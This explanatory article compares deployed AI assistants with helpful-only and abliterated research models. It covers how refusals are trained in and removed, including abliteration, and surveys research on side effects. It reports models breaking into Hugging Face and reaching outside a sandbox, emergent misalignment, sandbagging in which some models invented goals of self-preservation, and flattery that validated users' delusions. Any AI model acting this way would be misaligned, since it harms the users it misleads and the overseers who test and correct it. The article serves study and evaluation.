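# Safety behaviour in deployed AI assistants and in research models with reduced refusals

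## What separates a deployed assistant from a research model

A deployed assistant is the product the public uses, such as ChatGPT or Claude. It combines a large language model with software that a company runs around it. The model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and its developer trains it to help with most requests and decline harmful ones. The surrounding software supplies the model's instructions, monitors its inputs and outputs, and blocks some exchanges.

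Developers, outside evaluators and academics work with research models that the public does not get in that form. Many of these models refuse fewer requests than public assistants do, either because they were trained differently or because testers left the surrounding protections off. Much of the published evidence on dangerous AI behaviour comes from such models. Whether that evidence applies to a deployed assistant depends on how the two differ.

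### From raw text to refusals

Everything a model has learned sits in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Training adjusts them in stages.

Pretraining comes first and supplies most of the model's knowledge. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products the AI company released in September 2026, lists public web data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models as sources. After pretraining alone, a model continues text and has no settled habit of answering, so it may follow a request for a soup recipe with a second forum post asking for the same recipe.

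Post-training turns this into an assistant, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. People or other models write example answers, and the developer trains the network to reproduce them. Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models*, give the standard quantity that training makes as small as possible:

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the example answer, and the sum runs over every token of every example. If the examples answer questions about bombs with an apology and a polite refusal, training with this formula raises the probability of those words after such questions. The formula applies to refusals in the same way as to any other text, and nothing in it marks them as a matter of safety.

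Reinforcement learning works from scores instead of example answers. The network produces answers of its own, a person or another model or an automatic check rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. When the score depends on completing a task, such as writing a program that passes its tests, it is a task reward. Ko and colleagues use a variant, direct preference optimisation, that skips the separate scoring step. Each training example holds a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and training minimises

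−log σ( β · [ log P(y⁺|x)/P₀(y⁺|x) − log P(y⁻|x)/P₀(y⁻|x) ] )

P₀ is the model before this stage, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the new model may drift from P₀. The loss falls as the model favours y⁺ over y⁻ more strongly than P₀ did. The model therefore learns to refuse if the developer uses the refusal as y⁺, and to comply if the developer uses it as y⁻.

In 2021 Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and these three words became the usual shorthand for the goal of this training. In 2022 Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained assistants on human preferences and collected judgements of helpfulness separately from those of harmlessness. This separation makes it easy to train on the helpfulness data alone, which produces a helpful-only model that complies with every request, or nearly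 every request, including harmful ones. A safety-trained model learns from both sets of data. Later that year Bai and colleagues used a helpful-only model as the starting point for Constitutional AI, one of the best-known methods for training a harmless assistant. As Ko and colleagues recount, the model drafted answers to harmful prompts, criticised its drafts against a list of written principles, and then revised them.

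### What surrounds the weights

A refusal, in the strict sense, is the model's own output, so a model still produces refusals when its weights are copied to another computer. The protections described here are not included in the weights because they are separate software or text.

The simplest difference is the system prompt, which contains instructions that the developer places before the user's conversation. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its public site, claude.ai, and found that the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests, both in single questions and in longer conversations. Anthropic reports the same improvement for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, compared with using it through the API without a system prompt.

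A model acting as an agent runs commands and uses tools over many steps through a harness, the software that supplies the tools and the working loop. Small choices in the harness affect results. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, into working attacks, and it awards up to 16 flags for progress. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on it twice, with the same weights. In one run the model could stop at any point, and in the other the harness inserted a message to keep trying whenever the model quit early without full success. The average was 11.80 flags without these messages and 12.61 with them.

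Classifiers are separate models that flag or block dangerous exchanges. The cybersecurity protection on Fable 5.1 has two stages. A small detector, or probe, reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to hacking. A second language model then uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block the conversation. If it does, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable's place on most interfaces.

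The protections around a deployed assistant can change without any change to the model's weights. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes new biology classifiers for Fable 5.1 and the older Fable 5. They fire 85% less often on harmless elementary biology and medical questions than Fable 5's original classifiers, so Fable 5 became more accommodating without retraining.

### Why anyone wants a model that refuses less

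When a safety-trained model refuses a question about a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered. When testing for biological weapons risks, Anthropic found that refusals tended to make scores too low in expert red teaming (specialists playing the attacker), trials of how much the model helps people, and several automated tests. It took several of the scores from a helpful-only version instead.

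A model's refusal to do a task doesn't show whether it could do it. Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign without human help. The fully trained model refused. The helpful-only version tried but performed well below the level needed for an autonomous operation. The helpful-only version of the later Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of concern for harmful manipulation. Anthropic calls that result inconclusive because the test seems to have hit its ceiling and the targets were simulated people.

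Research also needs models that will read, judge or write harmful text. For example, a company may want an AI judge to grade answers under its own safety policy. Ko and colleagues describe a policy that treats information on dangerous substances as harmless if it is probably already on the web. A conventionally trained model judged a list of the chemicals in a bomb harmful despite this policy, while their helpful-only model applied the policy as written. They also asked models to pick the more helpful answer in each of 196 pairs, where one answer was more helpful but unsafe and the other was safer but less helpful. The helpful-only model's accuracy was 29.25% higher than that of the best alternative. The test and the model were both small, but the results show that a judge trained to follow one safety policy has trouble setting it aside.

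### Five kinds of model with reduced refusals

"Reduced refusals" covers several quite different arrangements. In the table, "weights" and "safeguards" mean a comparison with the assistant that the public uses.

| Kind of model | Do the weights differ? | Do the safeguards differ? | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version of a release model | Yes: it lacks the harmlessness training | Yes: testers normally run it without them | The developer's staff and invited outside testers |
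| Release model with its classifiers off | No | Yes: the developer switches them off for a test | The developer's evaluators and invited outside testers |
| Internal prototype with its own post-training | Yes: no public model has these weights | Often: production classifiers may be off | Staff inside the laboratory |
| Open-weight model whose refusals outsiders removed | Yes: the outsiders altered them | Yes: whoever runs the model decides what surrounds it | Anyone with suitable hardware |
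| Version with lighter safeguards for vetted customers | Not necessarily: Mythos 5.1 has the public model's weights | Yes: lighter in named fields, such as cybersecurity | Approved companies, researchers and security teams |

Real cases don't always match the rows exactly. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 came from an earlier point in training than the release, so the two differ by more than harmlessness training, although Anthropic calls the helpful-only version representative. That version also still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic uses "safeguards" for both harmlessness training and classifiers, so readers can easily mistake which of the two a given test left out.

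In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. OpenAI said they had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes" and ran without production classifiers, in a statement quoted at length in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). The test models therefore differed from a deployed assistant in both respects, and a result from them does not by itself show which difference mattered.

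Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download. Willison, a software developer, remarks that any restrictions in the leading Chinese open-weight models can likely be fine-tuned out, though he offers no measurement. Ko and colleagues instead started from the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and filtered refusals out of the post-training data, so there was little refusal behaviour to remove afterwards. Academics can study a helpful-only model this way without any laboratory's permission, but this model is far smaller than the ones that laboratories worry about.

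### One model under two names

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the clearest case of models with the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic's launch post *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Fable 5 as the public version and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas, at first for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The 5.1 pair, whose weights Anthropic describes as identical, kept this arrangement. The 5.2 pair, which replaced it on 9 November 2026, did too, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

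Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in source code, but its classifiers redirect requests for penetration testing (trial attacks on a system), exploit writing and scanning of compiled programs to an Opus model. They also redirect requests for life sciences research and development. Because the classifiers fired consistently on every cyber capability test Anthropic ran, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 is about as good as Opus 4.8 at those tasks, and it publishes no separate cyber scores for Fable 5.1.

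The effect also extends to ordinary benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. The two share the same weights, so retraining cannot explain the gap. When the classifiers were triggered on a cybersecurity task, Opus 4.8 finished it, and Anthropic says that this probably lowered the scores. Fable's score is best read as a measure of the model combined with its classifiers and the fallback to Opus 4.8, while Mythos's is closer to a measure of the model alone.

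The name "Mythos 5.1" can refer to more than one configuration. Anthropic describes it in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another, where it discusses its choice of models for testing, as having none. Both descriptions can be true because safeguards vary with the customer's type of access. The cyber tests ran with safeguards off, which Anthropic says reflects what customers with cybersecurity access get. Life scientists get a version with safeguards designed for professional research, and Anthropic says all other safeguards stay in place. For them, a score from the model without safeguards is an upper estimate of what the product will do.

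OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from 5 November 2026, announces a model trained specifically to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. This model, too, goes to trusted defenders. Because of its specialist training, comparing it with OpenAI's general assistant does not isolate the effect of the safeguards the way comparing Fable with Mythos does.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

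A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries, so removing refusals makes the measurement more accurate. In Anthropic's Firefox test, the model gets known crashes in an old version of the browser and instructions to turn them into an attack that reads a secret file and copies it elsewhere. Anthropic reports that with safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. The test left out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so these figures don't show how often an attack would succeed against a real user's machine.

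A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when nobody asks for misconduct. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes one in which Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5 in 39%. This kind of evaluation measures the model's restraint, so if a tester removes some of that restraint beforehand, the results may not apply to the original model.

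A model can be skilled at cyberattacks and still keep within its limits. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on a test of attacks against business software. On a separate test, it kept within its limits 99.93% of the time, even without the safety prompts that OpenAI uses in deployment.

Propensity figures are harder to apply to ordinary use. Most of the sandbox scenarios could be solved only by escaping, which is rarely true of ordinary work, so the 3.1% figure does not predict behaviour in customer use. The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

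## How refusals are trained in and taken out

Fine-tuning treats a refusal like any other example answer, so somebody has to write the refusals and decide which requests call for them. OpenAI uses a model given a written policy to do most of this work. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method the company used for GPT-5.

OpenAI calls its method deliberative alignment, and had already used it for two earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3. The method starts with a reasoning model, which writes out its working (a chain of thought) before it answers. The model receives a user's request, the safety policy for that type of request and an instruction to consult the policy. It then writes its working and an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompt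 and trains on only the request, the working and the answer. Because the working still refers to the policy, the trained model learns to recall the rules without seeing them.

Training examples set the initial behaviour, and reinforcement learning then refines it. In August 2025 OpenAI changed which responses score highly in this second stage.

### From comply-or-refuse to safe completions

Until then, the score depended on whether the model had correctly complied or refused. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary of the same research, describes this as a binary choice based on how harmful the request appears. The approach works well for openly malicious requests but less well for dual-use requests, where the same information could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose and the model has to guess which the user intends.

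Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two versions of a question about igniting a firework composition from a distance. Both ask for the same figures, but the first reads like an engineering exercise and the second opens by asking how to do it. o3 answered the first in full and refused the second, citing the policy on weapons in its reasoning. So it had learned to reason about the rules, but whether it applied them depended on the wording.

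The newer method, safe completion, scores the answer itself. One reward model rates how well the answer keeps to the policy, giving a safety score s between 0 and 1. Another rates how much it helps the user, giving a helpfulness score h on the same scale. Both see only the request and the final answer. The reward is their product:

r = h · s

Suppose someone asks a virology question whose full answer would include a dangerous procedure. With invented scores for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), the full answer might get h = 0.9 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare apology might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the procedure might get h = 0.6 and s = 1, for the highest reward, 0.6. Because OpenAI multiplies the scores, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation. If it added them instead, the dangerous answer would still earn 0.9.

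Helpfulness here includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer alternative. A model can therefore receive a high reward even when it has to decline the task.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The model was previously required to refuse anything that looked like a request for advice on wrongdoing, but it is now meant to consider whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. It can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. It still refuses a user who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if the information requested is general.

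Yuan and colleagues tested the change on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. They compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair differed only in the style of safety training. The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in architecture, training data and general ability.

GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Some of that gain may come from GPT-5 being a better model overall, so the controlled pair of models is better evidence of what safe-completion training does. In that pair, the training improved safety on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear. It left safety about the same on malicious prompts, with a small decline on those about illicit activity.

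The mistakes also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages cover only the unsafe answers, so they don't measure how often either model gave one.

In the controlled pair, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, but a bare refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale, so replacing apologies with safe advice was bound to raise the score. OpenAI's models also did most of the grading. As a check, the company had outside reviewers compare answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing its policy. In the controlled pair, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and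 the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

OpenAI still uses the approach, at least in how it evaluates models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section called "Safe Completions", which mainly measures the rate of safe completion by the model without the surrounding safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) keeps the same heading. The shared heading and measure don't establish that the reward formula is unchanged.

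Astra's training also added a second, stricter boundary, which OpenAI can switch on for accounts it considers risky, so that the same weights decline many dual-use requests they would normally answer. On ordinary settings, Astra's safety score on dual-use biology requests was 0.970, up from 0.911 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused harmless biology requests slightly more often. Later models have not improved steadily on every measure. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) got worse.

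### Three routes to a model that refuses less

The first method is to leave out refusal training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had never had safety training, to test whether such training affects how bad behaviour spreads through a model. In post-training, OpenAI first removed safety-related requests and refusals from the example data, so the model had no refusals to copy. It then trained the model using a reward model that rewarded answering every query, whatever the subject.

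Only people who control a model's post-training can use this method. They are usually the model's developers, although Ko and colleagues did something similar with a small open-weight model by starting from its pretrained version.

The second route starts with a finished, safety-trained assistant and trains it further on examples of compliance. The methods are the same as for teaching refusals, with the desired answers reversed. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) lists fine-tuning among the known ways to override safety training and gives a legitimate reason to do so: military staff may need to ask about terrorist tactics to defend against them.

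The third route, abliteration, alters the weights to weaken the model's internal signal for refusing. As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A direction is a pattern across those numbers, and the activations can contain more or less of it. Wang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Arditi and others, which found that a small set of directions captures much of the difference between refusing and complying. Editing the weights to weaken those directions removes most of the model's tendency to refuse but preserves most of what else it learned. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo* explains that the name combines "ablation" and "obliteration".

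Abliteration has spread quickly. WXXI News reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. They now outnumber models on the site whose guardrails were removed by other methods. According to ENTER.CO, an abliterated copy of a new open-weight model now appears in under three days on average, compared with more than 24 days in 2024.

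The three ways of removing refusals can produce models that also differ in other behaviour. Training a model to comply changes it through the examples the trainer chooses, while abliteration targets one pattern in the model and uses no new training examples. Describing a test model as having "refusals removed" is therefore incomplete unless the tester also says which method they used.

### The Tech Against Terrorism test

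In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that counters terrorist activity online, published the second edition of a benchmark that includes abliterated models. The organisation tested 162 models and ranked 134, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*.

Each model received 627 requests that a terrorist might make. ENTER.CO reports that these came from a set of over 200, each put in three ways, with the user openly claiming to be a terrorist, presenting the request as part of a clandestine operation, or claiming to be a safety researcher. Models are scored out of 100 on how consistently they refuse, with more weight on more serious subjects. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that a model fails if it scores below 90 or gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

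Eighty-one of the 134 models failed. Another 51 gave some useful advice, according to The National, and only two passed, both made by Anthropic. The rule is strict, since a model that errs once in 627 requests fails, as does one that answers nearly all of them. The scores are more useful for comparing a model with its altered copy.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before abliteration and about 3 afterwards. CBS News reports that the original refused to advise on a vehicle attack, while the abliterated version listed 18 points. The comparison is useful because both versions come from the same underlying model. All 13 abliterated models in the test failed.

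According to CBS News, the score measures only whether a model supplies the requested material, not whether anyone could use it in an attack. A long list of tactics may be wrong or too general to help anyone. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024, and its low score doesn't show how much dangerous knowledge it had to begin with. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the report found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models.

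Yacine Jernite, head of machine learning and society at Hugging Face, told CBS News that people should not equate "abliterated" with "harmful". A model that refuses whatever looks dangerous will also refuse some useful work. He cited Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in, in which the company switched to Chinese open-weight models after advanced closed models misclassified the work as an attack and refused. His objection concerns what people do with these models and does not change the drop in Llama's score.

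The test also found that models without abliteration answered differently depending on who users claimed to be. People who called themselves terrorists got a usable answer in just under 2% of cases, compared with 16.9% for people who claimed, without proof, to be safety researchers. Adam Hadley, the organisation's founder, said that a model which treats the two so differently "has been made polite" rather than safe. Some difference is reasonable, because real researchers ask such questions and, under OpenAI's own policy, models should take declared harmful intent into account. But an unverified claim is weak grounds for giving out mass-casualty information, and o3 made a similar mistake with the firework question.

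### How deep refusal lies

The abliterated Llama lost nearly all of its refusals but still wrote organised, relevant answers, so it evidently does not need whatever produces refusals in order to write them. If refusal were bound up with the rest of the model's knowledge, removing it should have done much more damage. The edit also takes so few resources that volunteers can make it within days of a release. People sometimes conclude from results like these that safety training adds only a superficial habit to a model that would otherwise help with anything, and there is good evidence for part of that claim.

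o3's sensitivity to wording supports the same conclusion. It responded differently to two requests for the same figures, even though it had been trained to reason from a written policy. A model that judged requests by what the answer would enable should have treated them similarly.

Other evidence suggests that the thin-habit account is too simple. Wang and colleagues also used a helpful-only version of o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI trained without safety data. It still refused requests in some domains, though it was often easier to jailbreak in those domains than the ordinary o3-mini. Anthropic's helpful-only Mythos 5.1 also refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. Such refusals may come from elsewhere in training, perhaps from web text that contains earlier assistants' refusals, but nobody has shown this for these two models.

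A model may still recognise harm after it stops refusing. When a self-declared terrorist asked the abliterated Llama for help setting up a fake charity, it replied "A clever and concerning plan!" and listed 20 tactics. The word "concerning" suggests that the model still recognised something wrong with the request. This is weak evidence, because it is a single reply and the user had announced the bad intent. But it fits an account in which recognising harm draws on much of what the model has learned, while turning that recognition into a refusal depends on a narrow mechanism that is easy to break.

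A compact internal signal does not prove that a behaviour is superficial. Wang and colleagues cite similar findings for toxicity, another broad behaviour that a small set of directions can describe. These networks may commonly represent behaviours compactly, and this may have little to do with safety training in particular.

Developers can also make refusals harder to get around. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In other jailbreak tests, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied none of the training data. Astra's refusal rates stayed high, which suggests that it learned to resist more than the jailbreaks it was trained on.

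Those tests measure resistance to prompts, but abliteration edits a model's weights. The unmodified Llama refused consistently enough to score 97, and that gave it no protection once someone could edit its weights. Outsiders can't make the same edit to Astra because OpenAI keeps its weights private. Astra's jailbreak results don't show how well its refusals would survive such an edit.

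## What else changes when refusals are trained away

Testers who use a helpful-only model usually want it to match the public assistant in everything except its refusals. That is hard to guarantee because fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that produce the rest of the model's behaviour. For their 2026 paper *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, Khursheed, Sosis and Roger tested existing helpful-only models for side effects, then trained their own to see where the problems came from. They did the work through MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, two training schemes for AI safety researchers.

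The most serious possible side effect is emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Helpful-only training could plausibly do something similar, since it often uses examples in which the model helps someone commit a crime.

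Domingues and colleagues use the term "emergent misalignment" only when both the question and the bad content in the answer fall outside the subject of the fine-tuning. A helpful-only model that explains how to make a weapon when asked is doing what its trainers intended, so that alone doesn't count. Testing such a model for emergent misalignment means looking at how it answers people who haven't asked for anything harmful.

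### Problems in existing helpful-only models

Khursheed and colleagues tested five models. Three were helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two were Jinx-32B, a helpful-only version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B, and an abliterated copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

The test for emergent misalignment used eight open-ended questions from Betley's study, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Jinx often gave extreme answers, including suggestions of dangerous or criminal actions and wishes for world domination. Some cited instructions to "ignore human laws and values" that nobody had given it. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and they were milder. Most were wishes for fewer restrictions or safety filters so that it could help users better. Both models and the abliterated Qwen also showed some misalignment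 on other tests.

The eight questions probably exaggerate how often such answers occur. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues chose them after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, 6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 20% on the chosen eight. The difference between Jinx and Sonnet 4 is still informative, since both answered the same questions.

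Some helpful-only models still refused some harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, a standard set of such requests, Sonnet 4.5 often refused and Opus 4.5 sometimes did, so capability tests could still underestimate what both can do.

When the researchers asked Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 about their harmful answers afterwards, both models often expressed regret and called the answers inappropriate. Their training had changed whether they complied, but it had not given them a consistent view that complying was right. In a discussion below the post, one of the researchers argued that compliance is superficial in these models, since they return to the original assistant's values under questioning.

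Evidence from inside other models fits this reading. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that three small models complied with most harmful requests after fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the later layers, the classifiers scored above 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, about the same as before the fine-tuning. The models still distinguished harmful requests internally, but no longer reliably refused them.

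Most of the helpful-only models that Khursheed and colleagues tested also ignored a system prompt telling them to refuse harmful requests, though they could follow other system prompts. An obedient model would have refused, so the training seems to have damaged the models' ability to refuse rather than made them more obedient. Developers therefore can't count on turning a helpful-only model back into a safe assistant by adding instructions.

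The models also behaved differently with vulnerable users. Jinx, helpful-only Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5, and the abliterated Qwen all supported users who expressed delusions. The researchers suggest that a model trained never to refuse a request may also learn not to challenge absurd statements. To test warmth, they sent messages that mentioned a painful event, such as a breakup or bereavement, before an unrelated question. Safety-trained models almost always offered sympathy before answering, whereas many helpful-only models answered the question and ignored the rest. A system prompt that emphasised compassion restored some warmth.

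Removing refusals from the Qwen models didn't make their answers candid. Alibaba's models avoid subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, either by refusing or by giving the party's view. In figures that one of the researchers posted in the same discussion, the ordinary Qwen3.5, when it reasoned before answering, gave the party's view on 72.5% of such questions and refused another 21%. The abliterated copy never refused but gave the party's view 96.5% of the time, so party-line answers appear to have replaced the refusals. For the three helpful-only Claude models, the combined rate of refusals and party-line answers was between 0% and 6.7%.

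### Sandbagging in helpful-only Opus 4.5

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. Khursheed and colleagues repeated a 2024 experiment by Meinke and colleagues in which a model does simple arithmetic. In the main version, the system prompt gives the model a goal, and the model then reads a document implying that a high arithmetic score will interfere with that goal. If the model then makes mistakes it wouldn't otherwise make, it is sandbagging.

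Helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than ordinary Opus 4.5. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as often as their ordinary counterparts or less often, so the increase isn't a general effect of removing refusals.

The written reasoning of the two Opus models suggests why they differed. Ordinary Opus 4.5 often identified the situation as an evaluation and rejected the setup, while the helpful-only version explicitly put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. The ordinary model may therefore have done better partly because it recognised the test, and it might behave differently in a situation that looked real. The helpful-only model was also following an instruction of sorts, because the goal came from its system prompt.

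The result still gives testers a reason to check for deliberate errors when a prompt contains a goal that a high score would work against. The experiment provides little evidence about how Opus would do on a test without such a goal, since that test wouldn't create the same conflict.

### Reproducing the problems with anti-refusal training

Developers haven't published how they made most of these models, so the tests can't show which training choices caused the problems. Khursheed and colleagues therefore trained helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models with 30 and 35 billion parameters. Their simple method, which they call anti-refusal training, used supervised fine-tuning on examples of compliance with harmful requests, then reinforcement learning that rewarded such compliance. They added maths problems to preserve the models' general abilities.

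The models showed many of the same faults, including some emergent misalignment, which generally increased as training went on. Haiku's misalignment was subtle. It often said it wanted greater capabilities, but only occasionally gave highly inappropriate answers. The models also very often expressed regret for their harmful answers when asked, flattered users and ignored system prompts that called for refusals. The one improvement was that the Qwen models became less censored, even in Chinese, although all the training was in English.

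Earlier research had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. To test whether fine-tuning itself was the cause, the researchers repeated the supervised stage with the harmful examples replaced by the same amount of harmless data. These models still refused most harmful requests and showed no flagrant misalignment. The harmful examples therefore seem to have caused the changes, at least in the supervised stage.

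The degree of misalignment also depended on which model wrote those examples. The researchers had three models answer the same harmful requests, kept only the answers that a judge rated harmful, and trained a separate copy of Qwen on each model's answers. One of the researchers called these experiments cursory and drew no firm conclusion about which property of the answers mattered.

Other runs began with pretrained models that had no assistant training. Some of them often refused harmful requests after learning to follow instructions from harmless maths examples alone. These refusals must have come from pretraining, which may also explain the refusals left in helpful-only o3-mini and Mythos 5.1. Anti-refusal training often misaligned the pretrained models more than it did finished assistants.

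### Giving the model a written character

Khursheed and colleagues then tried to repair the faults. They wrote a constitution, a document describing how a good helpful-only model should behave, and tested two ways of teaching it.

The first way was to add conversations in which the model was questioned about different parts of the constitution. These were used in both the supervised stage and reinforcement learning, where a judge model scored answers by how well they matched the constitution. The second way used the same conversations but added a stage before reinforcement learning, in which the model trained on synthetic documents about the character. Such documents can strongly affect what a model learns from later training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on the documents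 they had seen beforehand.

Both methods kept compliance with harmful requests high and reduced most side effects. The models showed less emergent misalignment and less regret, and the Qwen versions became less censored. The models were also better at following system prompt instructions to refuse, which the constitution specifically required. The models trained on synthetic documents very rarely expressed regret. When asked how they felt about a harmful answer, they said they had no feelings or ethical qualms about it.

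In its reasoning, the version of Haiku trained without the documents often cited its constitution and noted that it had no reason to refuse, while the version trained with them almost never mentioned the constitution and went straight to the task. The researchers take this as a sign that the second version had absorbed the character more fully, though it still sometimes described itself as a conventional helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

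Flattery was harder to fix. Models made with either method still often validated delusions, despite training meant to prevent this. They also showed more misalignment when they answered without reasoning first.

Training helpful-only models on the synthetic documents made them sandbag significantly more than ordinary assistants or the other helpful-only models that the researchers trained. They sometimes sandbagged even when the prompt gave them no goal, because they made one up in their reasoning, such as getting deployed or avoiding the removal of their knowledge. Testers therefore can't assume that a model with a more consistent character will perform as well as it can, though it may be more pleasant to work with.

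A repair can also hide misalignment instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 models trained to write insecure code under a system prompt telling them to be malicious. This technique, called inoculation prompting, makes a model look better on standard tests, but the misalignment came back under other system prompts, including ones that mentioned neither insecure code nor malice.

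To check for something similar, Khursheed and colleagues gave their repaired models harmful requests and then asked questions about seeking power. Misalignment rose slightly in the models trained on documents, but it stayed well below the level in other helpful-only models. An informal search for other triggers found none that worked consistently. This is somewhat reassuring, although no search can cover every possible trigger.

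The researchers also checked whether the models' calm answers concealed distress, by measuring internal patterns associated with emotions in their helpful-only versions of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen. The patterns for guilt and desperation were more active during harmful answers than harmless ones, but generally less active than the pattern for calm. The character training had little effect on the gap between harmful and harmless requests. So the regret that the plain anti-refusal models expressed probably wasn't a sign of strong negative emotion hidden by their training.

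### The 2025 result from helpful-only GPT-4o

A year earlier, Wang and colleagues reported results from OpenAI that seem less worrying. They put 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour to a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, and it scored 7% on misalignment. The problem was confined to a few narrow areas. In about half the misaligned answers, the model recommended suicide in response to a harmless question about a personal problem. Most of the rest were unrequested insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities.

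They then fine-tuned this model and the safety-trained GPT-4o on deliberately bad answers, including insecure code and incorrect advice about health, law and car maintenance. Both became broadly misaligned to a similar degree, so safety training had neither protected GPT-4o nor made it more vulnerable.

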